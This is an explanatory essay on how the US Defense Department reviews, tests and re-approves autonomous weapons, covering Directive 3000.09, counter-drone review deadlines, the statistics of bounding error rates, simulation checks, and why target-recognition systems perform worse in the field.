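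A ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches is therefore exempt from the senior review, but the drone that hunts for fighters in a town is not, because its targets are people. The first exemption is harder to apply because, as Just Security notes, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a weapon can be exempt if the armed forces say they never intend to use its autonomous mode, even though the two modes may differ only by a software setting. Under the directive, commanders need new approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. The directive also calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, and this record is among the first documents an auditor should request.

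**Approval before formal development.** Three officials must agree: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", accounts for risks to non-targets, and keeps each engagement within the intended time and area. They also check that realistic tests are planned and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Formal development starts after the early design work, so the department may already have spent years and a good deal of money on prototypes.

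**Testing.** Verification checks that the hardware and software match their specification, and validation checks that the weapon does what its users need. Developmental tests, which engineers run while they can still change the design, come before operational tests with ordinary troops. The directive requires all of this to be done under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It also requires a search for unanticipated behaviour. These duties apply to exempt weapons too, and however the department buys the weapon.

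The directive sets no pass mark for tests, but requires them to give "sufficient confidence", to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It defines such an engagement by what commanders or operators intended to attack, so an attack can be mistaken without being unintended. If a commander sends a drone against every lorry on a certain road, wrongly believing that only the enemy uses the road, a strike on a farmer's lorry would still hit the kind of object the commander intended. Testers who scored the drone only against the commander's intention could count that strike as a success, so the legal review has to examine the intention as well.

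**Approval before fielding.** At this stage, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials check results rather than plans. They verify that tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, that operators can understand and deactivate the system, that somebody will monitor changes in its environment and use, and that the full legal review is complete. "Fielding" includes giving troops a prototype for operational use, so experimental weapons used this way also need approval.

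In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Read literally, the waiver removes the two approvals and their checklists, but not the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive. Under a waiver, three senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone carried out those duties.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires notification of waivers. The committees do not have to publish any of these reports.

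### When a software update makes it a different weapon

Replacing a neural network's weights can change how it classifies every object without changing how the drone looks. Training it to recognise one more kind of launcher may make it worse at telling buses from lorries. In the earlier example of the launcher search, lowering the threshold raised the number of wrongly selected objects from 5 to 49 without any new code.

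Under the directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The legal review requirement appears broader because it covers an intended "modification", without the word "substantially". Changes made after the first operational tests must also undergo appropriate testing. The table applies these rules to a drone approved to hunt launchers in farmland.

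| Change | What the directive calls for | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The drone may also attack radar vehicles | New senior approvals if the target set differs substantially | How large a difference is substantial |
| Units will fly it over towns | New senior approvals if the environment differs substantially | How much a village or a suburb counts |
| Developers retrain the network on new pictures of the same launchers | Tests that "critical safety features" have not degraded | Whether the false alarm rate is one of those features |
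| Someone lowers the score threshold | The same tests | Whether a single number can make an algorithm substantially different |
| The drone goes on learning during missions | Extra tests of each new "operating state", as the test director decides | Whether new weights amount to a new state |

The Congressional Research Service says that any change to the operating state, for example through machine learning, would send the system back for testing. This rule on learning after fielding is firmer than the one in the directive, which defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A drone might have the same states before and after learning, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and yet attack different objects. The general duty to test further changes should still apply, provided that somebody knows the weapon has changed. But if a drone rewrites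 its own weights between two missions, its behavior could change before anyone has read the first mission's log. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights at approval and let the drone only collect data, which developers use to prepare the next version for testing.

Re-testing also conflicts with the requirement that officials see evidence, before they approve fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. If an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, the network may need an update just as often, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot meet each time. A workable approval would set bounds in advance: the same targets, the same kind of terrain, and error rates no higher than those in the approved file, measured on a protected set of trials. Updates within the bounds would need only a test report, and anything outside them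 would go back to the lawyers and officials. The word "substantially" leaves room for such a scheme, but the directive sets no numerical limits.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a later instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Software teams that use AI to generate or test code must record the models, versions and significant data sets involved, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction doesn't determine when a weapon needs a new review, but the records would help the people who make that decision establish what changed.

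### Test guidance, and two other countries

The Pentagon gives more detail in two other documents. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued by its operational test office in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook from its research and engineering office covers developmental tests of AI-enabled systems. The department's components must follow the manual, but the guidebook is only advisory. The important change for a weapon reviewer is that testing continues throughout the system's life, because the software and data keep changing after the first units receive it. Neither document sets a single acceptable error rate for all weapons, and it is hard to see how one could.

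Article 36 binds the United Kingdom, and military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank, carry out the reviews it requires. The centre described the procedure in 2016 but doesn't publish results. JSP 936, a defence ministry directive of November 2024 on "dependable" AI, adds rules for all AI, from office software to weapons. It makes named senior people responsible for AI risks and calls for assurance over a system's whole life. JSP 936 covers systems because they use AI, while the American directive covers weapons based on what they do without an operator. An anti-radar munition that follows fixed rules would therefore probably fall outside JSP 936, although it needs an article 36 review like any other weapon.

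Australia is also bound, and it explained its review process to the UN experts in 2018. A year later it presented the review as one layer in a "system of control" that also includes design, training, rules of engagement and evaluation after an attack. A layered system suits autonomous weapons because their lawfulness depends heavily on where and how people use them. But a reviewer who approves a weapon on the assumption that commanders will keep it away from towns needs some assurance that the later layers work. The Australian papers describe the system but don't show how it performed for any particular weapon.

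### Can the reviewers say no?

On paper, any one of the three American officials can stop a weapon, because all three must approve it. The directive's flowchart ends a failed review with "Do not develop or field the system." But all three belong to the department seeking the weapon, and at each stage one of them, the under secretary for research or the one for acquisition, is there partly to get new technology built or bought. The general counsel and the director of operational test and evaluation send representatives to the working group that supports the review, but they have no vote. The group's rules also limit membership to federal employees and serving members of the armed forces, so outside experts cannot join.

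The test director has more independence than the others. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge its trials, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. But the director's main power is to publish unfavourable findings, and the secretary can buy the weapon anyway. The office approves operational test plans only for the largest programmes and others that it chooses to oversee. Cheap drones that a service buys in small batches may never come under the office's oversight, in which case the service tests them itself.

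In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The following year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Duplication wastes effort, and a smaller office could concentrate on the riskiest weapons. But testing a classifier takes more specialist work than testing a shell, and the office's workload is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to build unmanned weapons rapidly and at scale, to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

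The Senate Armed Services Committee has meanwhile proposed expanding the same office's duties. Its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, which would make the review harder for a secretary to abolish. Liang reports that the draft would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. It would require weapons to keep records of target selection and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

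Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) casts doubt on whether the Pentagon will uphold meaningful safeguards at all. Its evidence is the department's decision in February 2026 to reject the conditions of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about whether a supplier may restrict how its customer uses a product, so it shows little about how strictly officials review weapons. The cuts to the test office better support this concern, because they leave fewer people who could find a fault.

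### The overdue update

The 2023 directive may not be in force much longer. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The deadline passed, and the new version had still not appeared publicly at the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report that relays the Washington Post. No text of an update can be found from the following months either, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to the public. It is unknown whether the Pentagon has issued an update internally. Congress must be notified of a change within 30 days, so some legislators could know of one before the public does.

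The memorandum suggests what the update might contain. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for an image classifier. It orders standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, an AI test range. It also bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule matters for re-review because a supplier could otherwise change a weapon's behaviour by sending a software update.

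In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said he feared the department would move too fast on the coming revision to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to protect the human role in law. Soldiers have good reason to dislike a weapon that might hit their own side, but that incentive is weaker where the victims of an error would be foreign civilians. The department told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its senior review exists to approve some weapons that work without an operator in the loop.

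### Legal reviews in ten days

The Pentagon has already shortened reviews for systems that detect and stop hostile drones. Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memo was meant to remove administrative delays. It requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, gives the main terms. Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.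 If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval.

Many of these systems only jam or detect drones. Those that shoot at drones on their own, with an operator watching, will often qualify for the directive's exemption for defending bases. Exempt systems don't need a senior official's approval, but they must still go through the legal review and the ordinary tests and safety checks.

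The case for speed is strong here. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a base that waits eight months for approval has no protection in the meantime. Drones change quickly, so a defence may be out of date by the time a slow review ends. If the Army has already tested an interceptor, the Air Force has little reason to repeat the trial. According to ExecutiveGov, JIATF-401, the task force in charge of counter-drone work, adopted standard testing guidelines in March. These should make one service's results more useful to another. The target is also a machine, so distinction is usually easier than with people. Ten days may be plenty of time for a lawyer to review a familiar weapon if the file is complete.

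Problems arise when the file contains little information or the setting is new. An interceptor that performed well at a desert range may encounter birds, hobby drones and light aircraft beside a city airport. The weapon and its configuration would be the same, so any dispute would be about whether the use had changed. The ten days run only from receipt of the necessary information, so a lawyer can delay the deadline by asking for trials near an airport. But delay counts as a risk in this system. An official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to JIATF-401, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's office. The published accounts mention no similar explanation for an approval. Over many decisions, this is likely to push hesitant officials towards approval.

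Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The September text sent completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through a deputy general counsel. The corrected copy sends them through the task force's own legal adviser and drops a line under which the deputy would have helped coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes. The new route places the task force, whose job is to speed up deployment, between the reviewing lawyers and the general counsel. This need not affect the reviews' conclusions, since the reviews are complete when the adviser receives them.

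The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons, and it doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said at a conference covered by the Associated Press that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". A deadline can make lawyers read the evidence sooner, but if the trials were too few or too easy, they will still approve the weapon on weak evidence.

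## How much testing would show that the error rate is low enough?

Testers have to estimate a weapon's error rate by counting its mistakes in a limited number of trials and working out which error rates would make that count unlikely. A short run of good results is weak evidence that the rate is low. For example, a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake.

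In each trial, the drone that hunts rocket launchers in farmland carries a dummy warhead and approaches one vehicle that the testers know is not a launcher. It fails if it starts an attack. The error rate is the chance that the drone starts an attack each time it meets a non-target. The law sets no numerical limit for this rate, so the 1% and 0.1% used below are only examples.

### The bound after a run without failures

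Call the error rate *p*. If *p* is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the drone's chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless *n* is small, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 trials without an error, the bound is 9.5%, and 3/*n* gives 10%.

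Solving the equation for *n* gives the number of error-free trials a test needs, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The drone would need 299 trials without an error to support an error rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support a rate below 0.1%. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same equation to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability.

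If the drone makes one mistake, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a bound of 1%, the requirement rises from 299 trials with no mistakes to 473 with one, 628 with two, and 773 with three.

Before testing starts, testers should decide how many mistakes to allow, because the choice also affects whether a good weapon passes. The table compares two plans that can each support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

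| True error rate | Chance of passing 299 trials with no mistakes | Chance of passing 473 trials with at most one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A drone that errs once in a thousand encounters would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time. The longer test requires 174 more trials, but far fewer drones of that quality would fail it.

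### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, the bound they calculated would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The chance that this particular drone's rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such drones usually are. If 20 manufacturers each enter a drone with a true rate of 1%, on average one will pass the 299-trial test by luck, and a buyer who looks only at the drone that passed will wrongly think it is better than the others.

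The bound also leaves the true rate uncertain. After 299 clean trials, the rate could be 0.9% or one in a million. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, testers have to observe about 96 failures, according to a formula from Kalra and Paddock. If the drone's true rate were 1%, that would take about 9,600 trials.

The bound also does not cover missed targets. A drone that could not fire would pass every trial, so testers need a second series with real launchers as targets. The calculation gives every mistaken attack the same weight, whether it hits an abandoned tractor or a full bus.

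### Why a thousand images are not a thousand trials

Video frames from a single encounter are not independent trials, because the vehicle, the light, the background and the camera are the same in every frame. If the network recognises a parked bus in the first frame, it will probably recognise it in the rest. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes about a thousand pictures of the bus in 33 seconds, so a tester who counted every frame as a trial could claim a bound of 0.3% on the error rate from one encounter.

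Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters:

effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the total number of images and *m* is the number from each flight. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results from one flight are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If *ρ* were 0.1, a fairly low value chosen for illustration, a thousand images from one flight would give about as much information as 10 independent trials, and a thousand spread evenly over ten flights would give about as much as 92.

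Testers can't measure *ρ* from a test with no failures, because they can't see whether failures come in clusters. The cautious approach is to count each encounter as one trial and to change the vehicle, place and time of day between encounters. Flying ten copies of the drone past the same bus doesn't help much, because all ten run the same network.

Independence also matters when a weapon has two classifiers that must agree before it attacks. If each errs 1% of the time, the pair errs 0.01% of the time only if their errors are independent, so testing each one 299 times is not enough to establish that figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 2% of buses stand under camouflage netting, and each classifier mistakes half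 of those buses for launchers but makes no other errors. Each then has an error rate of 1%. Even if their guesses about a netted bus are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.5% of all cases, which is 50 times the 0.01% calculated by multiplying their error rates.

### The same conditions and the same software

A bound on the error rate holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Littlewood and Strigini described reliability as a property of a program working in a particular environment, and wrote that nobody could calculate reliability in one environment from test results in another. Ideally, testers would list the encounters they expect in use, estimate how common each is, and draw trials at random in those proportions. But a desert range can't reproduce encounters among hedgerows, and an enemy may deliberately create situations missing from the list.

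The count of trials without failure also applies to only one version of the software. If the drone attacks a tractor in trial 250 and its developers retrain the network, the 249 clean trials tested a network that the drone no longer uses. A bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except a long run without failures after it. If the developers retrained the network on pictures from the failed trial, its success on those pictures doesn't show that it will succeed on new ones.

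Engineers have tried to keep using evidence from tests of earlier software versions by applying reliability growth models. These extrapolate from the gaps between failures, which lengthen as programmers remove faults. Most of these models assume that every fix works or that setbacks average out, which is doubtful for a retrained neural network. The method also gives diminishing returns, because common faults appear early and the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini examined data from a command and control system in which the mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12.

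### A separate bound for each combination of conditions

Suppose the drone may meet five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three camera angles and four types of vehicle. That makes 240 combinations. To support an error rate below 1% in each of them, testers need 299 trials without an error per combination, or 71,760 in total, which would take almost ten years at 20 a day. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 718,800. Each bound still has a 5% risk of being too low. For 95% confidence that all 240 bounds hold together, a standard correction raises the requirement for the 1% limit to 844 error-free trials per combination, or 202,560 in total.

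Testers could instead spread 299 trials over all the conditions, in the proportions they expect in use. This gives a valid bound only on the average error rate. If all 240 combinations were equally common, the drone could attack every non-target it met in one of them and still have an average error rate of 0.4%.

Real conditions are far more numerous. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, humidity, snow, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and says they could combine in billions to trillions of ways. It says that repeating identical conditions doesn't characterise a system and calls for "adequate numbers of test points", but its chapter on coverage gives no figure. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says that live testing of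 every combat scenario is "simply not feasible" and that testers should produce a defensible rationale for how much testing is adequate.

A single sample size wouldn't suit every weapon, because the right number of tests depends on the tolerable error rate and on how widely the weapon will operate. But each test plan could state the maximum error rate it aims to demonstrate, the conditions it covers, and how many mistakes it allows. Without these figures, a reviewer can't tell whether a test without mistakes is strong evidence of a low error rate or was simply too short to be likely to reveal any.

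Expensive weapons are often tested only a few times. The AARGM-ER, an American anti-radiation missile, had three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal year 2025, and FlightGlobal reports that only one succeeded. If these were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the missile's success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The failures may have been unrelated to target recognition. According to FlightGlobal, the test office expects formal operational tests to begin only after the missile reaches initial operational capability, planned for early fiscal year 2027.

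### Learning more from fewer live trials

A designed experiment varies several conditions at once, so that every trial gives information about all of them. In the example with 240 combinations, 20 well-chosen trials can include every possible pair of conditions, such as snow with woodland. The plan assumes that errors depend on no more than two conditions at a time. If the drone errs only when snow, woodland and a low camera angle occur together, all 20 trials may miss the problem. Even if the drone makes no errors in the 20 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is 14%, so this method is better for finding conditions that cause errors than for proving that the error rate is low.

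Such experiments are more informative if testers record the classifier's score in each trial as well as the pass or fail. If the attack threshold is 0.8 and a bus scores 0.75 for "launcher", the drone passed but came close to attacking it. If scores for buses rise as the light fades, testers can see the danger before any bus crosses the threshold. This works if scores change smoothly with conditions, but software can also fail abruptly on an unusual combination of inputs. The think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

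In a sequential test, testers review the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose they want to accept a drone with an error rate of 0.1% and reject one with a rate of 1%, with about a 5% risk of a wrong decision in either case. Under the standard rule for such tests, the drone passes after 326 trials without a mistake. Each mistake adds about 254 trials to the number required, and testers reject the drone if it makes two mistakes in the first 185 trials. A drone that errs 5% of the time would fail after about 40 trials on average, so sequential testing saves the most trials when the weapon is bad.

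Testers have to set the stopping rule before they start. Suppose they plan 299 clean trials, see one mistake, and then decide to carry on to 473, allowing for that one mistake. A drone with a true error rate of 1% can now pass at either point, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. Sequential tests also assume that trials are independent and that the drone stays the same throughout.

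Bayesian analysis uses evidence from before the test. It starts with a probability distribution for the error rate and updates it after each trial. The result is the probability that this drone's rate is below 1%, which a confidence bound doesn't give. If testers start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 298 clean trials bring that probability to 95%. If an earlier version of the drone completed 200 clean trials and testers count them in full, they need only 98 new ones. If they give the earlier trials half weight because the network has changed, they need 198. The weight is a judgement, and a test report should show how the answer changes if a sceptic chooses a lower one.

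A manufacturer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. For someone who starts with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is 86%. The formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

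### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run far more encounters than a test range can stage. The Department of Defense expects simulations that run faster than real time to examine trillions of scenarios. But if mistakes are rare, most of those runs will only show that the drone ignores an ordinary tractor. Testers can use a method called importance sampling, in which they make difficult cases more common in the simulator than in real use, then adjust the estimated error rate to account for the difference.

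Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a bus under netting at dusk. Testers run 10,000 simulated encounters, half of them with such a bus. The drone attacks 500 of the 5,000 netted buses, an error rate of 10%, so these buses contribute 10% × 0.001 = 0.01% to the overall error rate. If testers had sampled encounters at their natural frequency, they would have needed about five million runs to see 500 such mistakes. The other 5,000 runs still matter, because even if the drone makes no mistakes in them, the bound on the error rate for ordinary encounters is 0.06%, which is larger than the contribution from the netted buses.

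The calculation depends on three things that testers cannot confirm with the simulator alone. They must know how common netted buses are, because if the true figure is one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the buses contribute ten times as much to the error rate. The network must misidentify simulated netted buses about as often as it would real ones. Somebody must also have thought of including netted buses. Programs can search a simulator automatically for cases that make the drone fail, but only among the objects, weather and light that the simulator can represent.

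### Checking the simulator against live trials

The guidebook recommends using simulation alongside live testing, never in place of it. It advises testers to run the weapon's actual software in the simulator where practical, and to use simulators that the government owns, so that the developer doesn't control the evaluation. Some weapon software works properly only at normal speed, which removes much of simulation's speed advantage. Testers then run the same encounters live and compare the results, including their averages and how much they vary. If the live and simulated results disagree, the simulator's assumptions are usually wrong, and the testers have to correct them and repeat the affected runs.

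Live trials cannot directly confirm a very low simulated error rate. Thirty live trials without a mistake are consistent with a simulated error rate of 0.01%, but a drone with a true error rate of 1% would also have a 74% chance of completing all 30 without a mistake.

A more demanding check of the simulator is to run live trials in conditions where it predicts frequent failures. If it predicts that the drone will attack 10% of netted buses at dusk, 60 independent trials should produce about six attacks. If the simulator is right, the chance of seeing no attacks is only 0.2%, so that result would be strong evidence against it, as would twenty attacks. The Department of Defense similarly recommends that testers use their expensive trials on cases whose outcome is uncertain, because a trial that the system is sure to pass or fail adds little information.

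The modellers should not see all the live results before the simulator is checked against them. If they adjust the simulator until it matches 60 trials, only new trials can test its accuracy. A good match for netted buses at dusk also does not show that the simulator is accurate in snow.

GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, wants Pentagon policy to require repeated rounds of testing that use "digital twins", or virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

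### How rare a failure can tests rule out?

In the earlier launcher search, the drone passed 980 objects that were not launchers. At an error rate of 1% per encounter, it would wrongly select about ten of them. To average one wrong selection in ten such searches, the rate would have to be about one in 9,800, and showing that takes more than 29,000 trials without a wrong selection.

Self-driving cars present the same difficulty on a larger scale. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes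 and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any could be enough to show that their rates are acceptable.

Weapon testers have some advantages over car makers. They can stage encounters instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, and the error rates that armed forces tolerate may be much higher. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy requires sophisticated technology, while protection against the system's own faults calls for simple designs. But car makers can test on the roads where their customers will drive, with a human ready to take over. They can also use the death rate for human drivers as a target. Calculating a similar rate for soldiers would require counting the vehicles they correctly left alone as well as the ones they wrongly attacked.

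Direct testing would take far too long to show that a system meets the most demanding safety requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Reliability growth models don't make the testing time practical either. For one program Butler and Finelli analysed, such a model implied that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target.

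Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian methods. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but need a system that will more likely than not run for a million hours without failing, they must essentially believe that it will before they test it.

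Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough even for their one-in-a-billion target. The receiver of the anti-radar munition comes fairly close to this. It makes few decisions on each mission, and engineers can play it recorded radar signals in quick succession. They can check its answers automatically because they know which radar produced each recording. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an output can otherwise take longer than producing it.

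A drone that hunts for fighters in a town is difficult to test live, because each encounter needs actors, buildings and someone to establish what each person's status was meant to be. Supporting a claim of one false engagement in a million encounters would take about three million test encounters with no false engagements. A manufacturer who made that claim would therefore be relying almost entirely on a simulator and on what its engineers already believed.

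## Why do systems that score well on benchmarks do worse in the field?

Developers usually report a system's benchmark accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on a fixed set of labelled test data. This figure predicts performance in combat only if the test data match what the weapon's sensors will record there. Often they don't, because weather, terrain and the enemy all change what a sensor records. Even when the sensor data do match, a system with a good benchmark score can still attack many things that aren't targets, because targets are much rarer on most battlefields than in most test sets.

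Much of the public evidence comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence to propose targets. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person can discard a wrong detection before anyone attacks, whereas an autonomous weapon with similar recognition software would act on it.

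### A different angle, season or landscape

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. A neural network learns regularities in its training images, such as the outline of a missile seen from the side. Seen from above, the same missile has a different outline and shadow, and the network may not have learned any pattern useful for recognizing it.

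In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program worked with data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. With data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but it estimated that it was right 90% of the time.

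The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the trial which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson also didn't say how many trials there were. He was more worried by the misplaced confidence than by the low accuracy, and that seems right for an autonomous weapon. If wrong answers have confidence scores of about 0.9, a weapon with a threshold of 0.8 will accept them all unless it has a separate way to detect unfamiliar scenes.

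The effect of weather is easier to isolate. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) describes software that helps drones find missing people, and compares its accuracy on test images with and without computer-generated falling snow. Snow reduced the accuracy of a simple neural network from 73.1% to 58.2%, and that of a deeper one, a ResNet, from 94.3% to 89.7%. The ResNet's error rate therefore nearly doubled, from 5.7% to 10.3%. Real snowstorms also bring flat light and wet lenses, which the added snow doesn't reproduce.

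Maven had the same problem on a larger scale. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines. People there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in the snow or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets. A drone that can't make that distinction might waste its warhead on a wreck or hit the medics working beside it.

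Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. They began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the suppliers retrained their algorithms. Retraining can reverse much of the decline, but in this case it required images of the enemy's equipment in the new landscape, which an army may not have until the war has started.

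Images of enemy weapons from many angles are hard to get in peacetime. A car maker can film pedestrians on any street, but few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side. The researcher and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings has said that armed forces have plenty of images from one viewpoint and very few from others, and she describes the result as brittleness. Armed forces have also sometimes thrown data away. When the Maven team wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. Developers can fill gaps with artificial images, but these contain only the variations that somebody thought to include.

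### Learning the background

During training, a network uses whatever helps it to separate the labelled classes. If most tanks in the training pictures stand on sand and most lorries on asphalt, the network can use sand as evidence for "tank", and nothing in the training procedure discourages this. The network will do well on test pictures with the same pattern, but it may miss tanks on grass and mistake lorries in the desert for tanks.

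The best-known military example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that American defence researchers collected in the 1990s and that has been a standard benchmark ever since. Each image includes echoes from the ground around the vehicle, and the collectors generally recorded each type of vehicle on its own patch of ground. Other researchers later removed the vehicles from the images and trained classifiers on the ground that was left. These classifiers still identified the missing vehicle much more often than chance, so a classifier can owe part of a high MSTAR score to recognising the ground rather than the vehicle.

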